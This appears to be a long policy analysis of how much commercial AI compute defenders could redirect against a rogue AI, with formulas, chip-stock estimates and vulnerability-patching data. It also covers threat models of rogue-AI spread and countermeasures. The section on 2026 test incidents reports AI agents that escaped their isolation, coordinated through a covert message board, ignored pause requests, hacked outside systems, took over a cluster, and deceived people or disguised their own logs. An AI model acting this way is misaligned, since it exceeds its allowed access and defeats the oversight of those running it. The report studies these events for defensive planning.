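# Redirecting commercial AI computing power to defense against a rogue AI: how much could be used, and how fast

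## Owned compute and usable compute

AI at today's scale runs on very large numbers of specialized chips, whose computing power is called compute. Companies and governments acting lawfully own most of it. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators, outside their control, and can obtain compute for itself. It would presumably start with very little, which is one reason to expect the lawful side to win a conflict with it.

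The argument from resource share is that defenders can make up for their handicaps with more compute. An owner with twice the chips can run twice as many copies of a model, or let the same copies work longer on each problem. Defenders do work under limits that a rogue AI can ignore. They need legal authority before they touch someone else's machines, they have to test a patch before putting it on a hospital's network, and people must approve much of what their own AI systems propose. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that attack may be easier than defense, that people may not trust even well-behaved AI systems enough to let them act, and that defenders run short of resources. He doubted that better cybersecurity or global coordination would fix this. But if all these limits leave a defending chip one tenth as useful as one the rogue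 AI controls, defenders with a hundred times the compute still have ten times the effective compute.

The same premise can also support the opposite conclusion. Holden Karnofsky argued on the blog Cold Takes that AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, because they could come to outnumber people and have more resources. Both sides of the dispute accept that numbers matter a great deal, but they disagree about whether humans or the AIs would have the advantage in numbers.

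The objection is that the argument compares the computing power defenders own with the computing power the rogue AI is using, which are different kinds of quantity. Ownership figures include, at full value, chips that are halfway through a customer's training run, chips in countries whose governments won't cooperate, and chips that can't run the defenders' software. None of these chips helps with defense on the first day of an emergency.

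### Chips, models and two kinds of work

An accelerator is a chip built for the repetitive arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. A cluster is many accelerators in one place, connected by a fast network so they can work on one job.

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on examples. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. It used to need relatively little compute,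 but newer "reasoning" models produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more compute. Defenders could therefore benefit from extra chips without training a new model.

They would first have to copy the weights onto those chips. A leading model's weights are among the most valuable things its developer owns, and copying them to an unfamiliar data center adds another place where they could be stolen.

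Which chips are useful depends on the job. If defenders want to search a million software packages for security holes, they can give each package to a different copy of the model. The copies don't need to communicate, so a site in Oregon and a site in Finland can each take half the list. A divisible workload like this spreads easily across sites, as long as each site can run at least one copy of the model. For a large model, that usually takes several accelerators working closely together.

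Training is the standard example of a tightly coupled workload. At each step, every accelerator processes its own slice of the data, then all of them combine their corrections to the weights before continuing, so a slow link or a stalled machine holds up the rest. Developers have methods for training across separate sites, but they still usually use one big cluster with a fast internal network. Ten thousand available accelerators spread across fifty sites might be nearly as useful for scanning code as the same number in one cluster, but of very little use for retraining a large model by next week.

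### From nominal to applied compute

It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- Nominal compute is all the AI computing capacity that lawful owners hold, whatever it is doing now.
- Mobilizable compute is the part of nominal compute that defenders could lawfully reach, free and get running their software by a stated time.
- Applied compute is the part of mobilizable compute that is actually doing useful defensive work.

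The resource-share argument usually quotes the first. What matters in a conflict is the third, which can be estimated as the smaller of two amounts:

**Applied compute = the smaller of (a) N × r × y × k × e and (b) what defenders can put to use.**

N is the nominal stock, measured in a common unit because a new accelerator does several times the work of an old one. The share that defenders can lawfully access is r. Of that, y is the share that is idle or that its users can release, and k is the share of those machines that can run the defensive software. The last term, e, is the efficiency that remains after the work moves, since untuned software and slower networks reduce it.

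Each share applies only to the capacity left by the one before it. Suppose 40% of reachable machines are free and 60% of reachable machines can run the software. The share that are both could be anywhere from zero, if the free machines are exactly the ones with unsuitable chips, to 40%, if all the free machines are suitable. Multiplying the two figures gives 24%, which is right only if free machines are as likely as the rest to be suitable. Idle capacity is probably not a random sample of all capacity, so k has to describe the free machines in particular. A machine with a poor network can count either in k as unable to do the job or in e as doing it slowly, as long as the same loss isn't subtracted twice.

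In an example with invented numbers, defenders own 100 units of compute and a rogue AI has one, which it uses fully.

| Step | Share kept | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal stock (N) | | 100 |
| Lawfully reachable (r) | 0.7 | 70 |
| Idle or releasable (y) | 0.4 | 28 |
| Able to run the software (k) | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| Efficiency after the move (e) | 0.5 | 8.4 |

None of the shares looks disastrous alone, but together they cut a 100-to-1 lead to 8.4 to 1. The mobilizable compute is 16.8 units, and half of that is lost in the move.

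In this example, perfect legal reach would raise the total from 8.4 to 12 units, while getting every reachable machine released would raise it to 21. Raising the smallest share to 100% always adds the most compute, although that share may also be the hardest to raise.

Amount (b) can also be the limit. If defenders have only five units' worth of tasks ready, because the people who approve patches can't keep up or because nobody has decided what to run, applied compute is five and more machines add nothing. All of these quantities change at different rates, so an estimate for the first hour may not hold for the first week. The nominal stock barely changes within a month. Legal reach tends to jump when an owner consents or an official signs an order, while the share of machines that can run the software rises as engineers adapt it.

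The rogue AI's compute should be discounted too, since assuming that it fully uses its one unit is generous. It has to find machines, pay for them or break into them, move its own weights and avoid notice. If it wastes half of its unit, the defenders' lead in this invented example goes back up to 16.8 to 1.

Theft, by contrast, strongly favors the rogue AI. Suppose it takes over five of the defenders' 100 units, bringing its total to six, and runs them all at full efficiency. The defenders still own nearly 16 times as much compute, with 95 units to its six, but their applied compute is only 7.98 units to its six, or about 1.3 times as much. Each stolen unit reduces the defenders' applied compute by 0.084 units and can increase the rogue AI's by a full unit.

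### What counts as a rogue AI emergency

Several of these shares may stay close to zero until someone with authority decides there is an emergency. Official and research writing mostly uses the term "loss of control", which has no agreed meaning.

The stricter definitions of loss of control depend on whether people can regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as advanced AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) emphasize oversight that fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose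 AI, with potentially catastrophic results. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, compared these definitions and proposed three grades of loss of control instead. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Redirecting commercial compute makes sense mainly in the middle grade, because a deviation rarely justifies the disruption and a strict loss of control would leave it too late to respond. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss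 of Control Risk* has a similar top level, level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work.

Grades don't determine when to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in companies' safety frameworks for triggering an emergency response to an incident, and warned that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A year earlier, in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to plan for specific AI emergencies and suggested identifying the triggers for those plans in advance.

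Efforts to contain a rogue AI can also reduce the compute available for defense, because operators can't run defensive models in a data center they have switched off to deny the rogue AI compute. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes escalating measures for adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. The mildest class includes deploying "countermeasure AI", which needs compute. The next class includes denying compute infrastructure to the rogue system and shutting down networks.

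### The test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had acted against real outside systems or people during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's case was the largest. Each agent was a running copy of a model with its own task, and the company had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found that they could leave files on an internal software server, which they then used as a message board and to reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their test. The evaluation institute METR counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and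 files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Anthropic's four incidents each involved a single instance of its model Claude. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September the company had revised that view. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described the behavior as misaligned, because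 the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. One agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

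These cases show that some current models will break into outside systems and deceive people without being instructed to, at least when they are struggling with a hard task. They are much weaker evidence about an AI with an agenda of its own, because the tests ran with reduced safeguards and most of what the models did served the assigned exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination and no concealment. In the other cases, OpenAI's agents coordinated extensively, and AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. All of this was probably deviation by the Apollo grades. The stricter definitions don't apply because the operators kept or regained control.

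The wider research is no more conclusive. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". These ratings grade the quality of the evidence and are not probability estimates, and the review covers models only up to mid-2025.

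Any promise to have compute ready "within a day" counts from the alarm, and by then a rogue AI may have been active for weeks. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, but the behavior had begun three days before the alert. At OpenAI, the first message-board entry dates from May 12, and the company began stopping the test runs on July 19.

The models had problems too. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways to get money for one. All of them failed, but it then found a free email provider that worked. OpenAI's agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they needed, because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it. But the agents also pooled computing power across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and on July 19 they gained full administrator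 access to one of its research clusters, which any count based on ownership would have assigned to the defenders.

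## Deciding what defenders would run and who would run it

The amount of compute defenders can use, amount (b) in the formula for applied compute, depends on more than chips. Somebody has to choose the jobs, find a model that is good at them, connect it to the right data and act on the results.

### Five kinds of defensive work

| Job | Does it split across sites? | Memory and network | What people still have to do |
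|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Yes, by package or file | Memory for one copy of the model; slow links between sites are fine | Confirm the flaw, accept the fix, release it, install it |
| Searching networks for intruders | Yes, by organization | The same, plus a good connection to the logs | Open up the logs; disconnect machines, replace passwords, rebuild servers |
| Analyzing the rogue AI's behavior | Reading its traces does; experiments on a captured copy split less well | Modest for reading; an isolated cluster for a captured copy | Judge what it is trying to do and choose a response |
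| Running many defensive agents | Mostly | One copy of the model can serve many agents, but each needs working memory | Give the agents accounts and permissions; approve risky actions |
| Training or adapting a model | Poorly | Several times the memory of inference; a very fast internal network | Assemble the data; test the new model before relying on it |

For every job except training, the basic unit is about one server. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory. A single accelerator normally has less than that, but a server with eight recent ones has enough. Developers already divide up code searches. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the toolkit the company shares with security teams helps Claude map a body of code and start "subagents" to scan it.

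The work of searching networks is harder to move to other data centers because the logs are large and private. A bank is unlikely to send a year of login records to an unfamiliar data center, so its own servers, or those of its usual cloud provider, may be the only ones that can search them.

Analysis might not need many chips. If each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident were 1,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, typically about four characters), the whole record would total 70 million tokens, which a few servers could process within hours. Experiments on a captured copy of the rogue AI could use more chips, but operators would want those machines disconnected from all outside networks, which rules out most rented capacity.

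Training needs the largest sites. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the power planned for military computing centers by the work they would do: 100 megawatts or more for training the largest models, 10 megawatts or more for work such as adapting models to a region's data, and at most 1 megawatt for analyzing drone footage and signals in the field. These figures are building plans, not technical minimums, and defenders could adapt a small model with much less power.

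It isn't obvious who would choose among these jobs. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council Principals Committee had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such a committee can decide how far the government should go, but it isn't equipped to decide whether a given cluster should scan router software or read hospital logs. Engineers at the AI developers, the cloud companies and a few government cyber agencies would probably make that choice.

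### RAND's hunter/killer AI

The most ambitious defensive job proposed is an AI that goes after the rogue AI directly. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the worst case, a rogue AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looks for measures the United States could take alone and at short notice, and examines nuclear detonations in space to damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and two kinds of defensive AI.

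One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI occupies and use up their processing time. It would have to break into systems and keep rewriting itself faster than the rogue AI could remove it. Vermeer suggests that it would ideally have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Digital vermin would run mostly on the machines they invade, so they would need little of the defenders' own compute.

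The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It too would have to break into systems, and it would have to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer doubts it could do both, because a tool with less independence than the rogue AI may lose to it, and guardrails may also slow the tool down. The test incidents of 2026 make the worry about control more concrete, because several agents broke into computers outside their exercise even though their orders were narrower than those of a hunter/killer AI, which would be told to break into computers.

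Vermeer points out that hunter/killer AI could have whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for machines. He thinks this advantage might be enough to make up for the guardrails if capability depends on available compute. This is the resource-share argument again, and it depends on the data centers being ready to use.

Vermeer considers defensive AI more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He suggests deploying it before any internet shutdown. After a shutdown, it couldn't reach many of its targets. A hunter/killer AI won't use any chips in the first days of an emergency unless someone has built and tested it in advance.

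### From finding flaws to installing fixes

Finding software flaws is much further along, and is the best test of whether defenders would run short of chips or people first. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The company also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Open-source code is public, and volunteers maintain much of it.

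*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows how many flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by May 22 and how many of those had patches. Anthropic (2026) updated the count on November 2.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

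Between those dates, Anthropic's models found about 91 new candidate flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remain. The real backlog is smaller because some reports are wrong, duplicate or trivial, and many are recent. Software companies customarily allow 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public.

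More accelerators wouldn't have helped much. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check its candidates, and by November they had checked 6,376, about one in six. They confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this check. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without it. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. By May, several maintainers had told the company that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

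Critics think even these figures overstate the program's results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them added in the two months in which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributed the gap between 217 and 629 to different ways of counting. The lower figure is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher one includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied. He also pointed out that the program's 94.2% accuracy rate applies only to the sixth of candidates that outsiders have checked, and that it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as correct.

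The unchecked reports can be much worse. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejected the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details behind its numbers.

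A large number of candidate bugs doesn't mean an equally large amount of useful work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot at GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings came down to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's much smaller program checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the bugs in 80% of its 120 reports.

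AI-written patches often don't work. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview with a co-author of a study of their success rate, gives the rough result in its title. Developers also add some working fixes to a project's main code but not to the released version that people run, a problem Bressers (2026) covered in another interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, predicted strain at a later stage, in the systems that organizations use to release, upgrade and certify software.

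Installation is the step with the least data. Anthropic warns that its 629 patches may not be widely installed, but doesn't say how many are. Publishing a patch can help the attacker until users install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A rogue AI could read the defenders' patches as they came out and attack anyone who hadn't installed them.

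### The case that agents can supply the labor

The slow pace of open-source fixes might reflect how volunteer projects work more than a shortage of skill. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its users patched over 2,100 flaws with an ordinary public model, Claude Opus 4.7. They patched about 100 a day, some 30 times the rate for the open-source reports. Anthropic gave no breakdown by severity, but it convincingly attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, without having to persuade a volunteer first. Mozilla also found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Other vendors have sped up too. Security Affairs reports that Oracle, which used to patch slowly, now issues critical security updates every month.

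Agents have also replaced skilled labor outside software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the US military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq invasion.

If agents can check each other's findings, write patches and run the tests, defenders could use more chips to make up for a shortage of human reviewers, which would raise amount (b) a lot. This substitution is already happening at companies that own their code and have good automated tests. They include the largest software vendors, which can also push updates to millions of machines.

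The argument is weaker where defenders need to change systems that belong to someone else. An agent can write a patch for a water utility's control software in minutes, but the utility still has to accept it, find a safe time to restart the equipment and perhaps send a technician. Defenders also need people who can tell when the agents are wrong. Lee (2026), the AI chief at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thinks the scarce skill is judging when to trust the machine and when to override it. He advises managers to pick two people who know their systems well and give them time to practice on the existing backlog. This skill takes weeks to learn, so most of the people who have it on the first day of an emergency will be those who are practicing now.

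### Who may use the strongest models

A defender with staff and chips may still lack the right model. In May, Anthropic said it had held Mythos Preview back because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Meanwhile, it let security professionals who passed a verification program use its other models without some of the usual restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes plans to widen access and to shift the company's help from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches deployed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, released in November 2026. Fable is generally available but has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is for cybersecurity and biomedical organizations that apply.

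IAPS, a policy institute, calls this general approach "differential access", in which developers shape who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders have an advantage. It makes sense as long as attackers can't get something equally good elsewhere. But in an emergency, an organization that hasn't applied would have no practice with the model and would start with a version whose safeguards may block part of the job, such as writing a test attack to prove that a flaw is real.

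Defenders can also lose access to a model. Until early 2026 the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's models for generative AI on its classified networks. Then the two fell out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic had become. The official, Emil Michael, said he couldn't easily switch to other models because fitting one into a classified system takes a lot of work. In September he said the changeover was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), with the Maven part having finished months earlier.

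Defenders' speed would depend on their tools as well as their models. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. That twelvefold difference is larger than most plausible gains from adding chips. The official had no programming access and no way to build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. But Stanley testified in May that the platform had deployed over 60,000 agents, so perhaps the two meant different things by "agents", or some users have tools that others lack.

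### Operation Epic Fury

Military demand for AI jumped during the war with Iran. Operation Epic Fury began in February 2026, and US forces used Maven to help strike about 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley told Congress that the number of users had grown fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold.

The expansion built on a system that already worked, Project Maven, which began in 2017. By 2024, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources of data, according to CSIS. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering the data. Defenders against a rogue AI would need a similar system for network logs and software inventories, and couldn't build most of it in a month.

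New tools did appear quickly once the foundation was there. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, normally keeps its data scientists in a separate building. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that for Epic Fury it put them on the operations floor, where they produced about 33 apps in two weeks. They aimed for a first working version within 24 hours. One tool summarizes the previous day for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four or five people hours.

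The published usage figures are confusing. The main accounts are Stanley's testimony; Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), which quotes a Pentagon spokesperson; and DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, which covers a speech by Stanley.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4 times as many | Stanley |
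| Daily AI data consumption | 8 times as much | Stanley |
| Usage, month to month | Up 89% classified, 38% unclassified | Breaking Defense |
| Peak daily tokens | Up 4,425%, to about 20 billion "at one point" | Breaking Defense |
| Daily tokens in agentic workflows | 894 million | DefenseScoop |

The two token counts differ by a factor of 22, but they probably measure different things. Agentic workflows are only part of Maven's use, and 894 million may be an average, while 20 billion was a peak. A rise of 4,425% is about a 45-fold increase, so the earlier peak would have been around 440 million. The eightfold figure can't refer to the same peak, and Stanley gave no starting date for it. A WIRED article, excerpted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*, gave the peak of 20 billion a day as the rate for all 38 days, which would probably greatly overstate the total.

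Epic Fury is also the best evidence against the idea that chips would be the last thing to run out. In the same speech, Stanley called compute a bottleneck and said his biggest fear was failing to keep up with demand. SCSP, a think tank, later cited the surge when it proposed a strategic compute reserve.

But the military was short specifically of compute approved for classified work. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy user of a commercial service can use a quarter of a million tokens a day, so twenty billion tokens is the daily use of 80,000 such people, which is a small load for the commercial AI industry. Stanley was worried about capacity at every classification level, and chips in an ordinary commercial data center can't take classified work until officials approve them. The Pentagon had just signed agreements with eight companies to bring their AI onto its classified networks.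 Use has kept growing since the war. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported over 100,000 users in September, up from the more than 50,000 that Stanley gave in May.

### When extra chips would sit unused

People and permissions seem to run out before chips when defenders work on other people's systems. Where they own the code and the data and have prepared tools, as Maven's users did, chips can run out first. A rogue AI emergency would involve both situations, and more machines would add little under any of these conditions:

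- **Reviewers are already behind.** Suppose ten reviewers can each check five findings a day and one server produces ten. Five servers keep them busy, and a sixth only lengthens the queue, unless it does some of the checking itself.
- **The model can't go where the chips are.** Its developer may refuse to copy the weights to an unfamiliar site, or the defender may not have permission to use the model at all.
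- **Owners haven't opened their networks.** Agents can't search logs they can't read.
- **The remaining work is physical**, such as replacing routers or restarting equipment at a power station.
- **The only job left is training**, and the free machines are scattered across many sites.
- **Nobody has prepared the work.** In 2020 volunteers offered their computers for COVID-19 research faster than scientists could prepare calculations for them.

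## Counting the compute that exists and the part that is idle

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so the nominal stock, N, has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It usually counts in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia GPU that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips by comparing their maximum rated speed in 8-bit calculations with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is rated for about 2.3 times as many per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

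### Sales, power and spending

The world totals are estimated mainly from chip sales. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware, splits it among chip types using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each chip type's share by its estimated price. These prices are uncertain; for example, the estimate for the GB200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, ranges from $33,000 to $42,000.

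Nvidia has provided one good check on this method. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100-generation chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low and its H100-generation figure is slightly too high, so the errors partly cancel. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's total is about 7% below Nvidia's. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and there is no equivalent check.

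Estimates for single sites start from electrical power instead. Analysts look at satellite images, permits and company statements, and often infer the power from the visible cooling equipment. Epoch says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 1,000 megawatts (MW) could easily have 750 or 1,350.

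Converting power into chips adds a second error. Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, provide nearly 1,200, according to site figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Adding up known sites also misses much of the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed over 500 systems from public data, but owners don't announce everything they build, and the large sites Epoch AI tracks hold less than half of the computing power it estimates exists worldwide. The world's total AI power can't be used as an independent check on sales figures, because Epoch AI calculates that total from the same figures.

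The third method, for companies that rent chips, divides their cloud spending by the price of a chip-hour. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares this method with the power method for OpenAI. The estimates for the end of 2025 were close, at 1.64 million H100-equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power, but a year earlier the spending estimate was about a third higher. The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. It reportedly spent 42% as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025, yet according to an OpenAI memo it had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain some of the gap, and the memo may also be unreliable because OpenAI was describing a competitor.

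An estimate for one company or site can be wrong by half or more. The estimate of the world total is probably more accurate, because Nvidia chips make up most of that total and the Nvidia estimate held up well when checked.

### About 50 million H100-equivalents

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than the roughly sixfold rate Epoch AI gives for 2023. Google's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

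The whole stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it grows at that rate through December, the total sold will reach about 52 million. Estimating from yearly additions gives nearly the same total. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year, and adding 2.5 times as many in 2026 would bring the total to 53 million.

Not all of these chips are running. Nvidia and others record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may reach a working data center months later.

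| H100-equivalents | End of 2025 (Epoch AI) | End of 2026 (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 52 million |
| Running, if installation takes one quarter | 16 million | 42 million |
| Running, if it takes two quarters | 12 million | 31 million |

Far more chips have been sold than are running, because the industry is growing so fast that more than 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old.

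H100-equivalents are also a poor measure for some jobs, because they reflect rated calculation speed, while an AI agent working through a long task depends heavily on how fast the chip can move data. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate how much code scanning or log searching the newest chips can do, and defenders who could only get older chips would have less capacity for this work than the total implies.

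### Owners, locations and users

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about a quarter. This concentration would make mobilization easier, because five companies could in principle release most of the world's supply.

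An American company can build data centers in Finland or Malaysia, so where compute is located can differ from where its owner is based. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch's ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips, so they somewhat understate China's share.

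Even the largest sites hold a small share of the total computing power. As of November 2026, the largest site Epoch AI tracks is the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of power for computing equipment. Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August, or roughly 2% of the stock. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

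Owners often aren't the users. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use some of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
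| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together that is about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the compute then running if installation takes one quarter, or about half if it takes two. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, so their share is probably larger now.

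### Training, research and everything else

OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the rest for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the final training runs of released models take less than half of the research and development compute. The remainder goes to experiments, generating training data and training unreleased models.

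If the other four developers divide their compute as OpenAI does, which is a guess, the five together were using about 3 million H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025, and final training runs used less than 1.5 million. That is roughly a tenth of the world's running compute.

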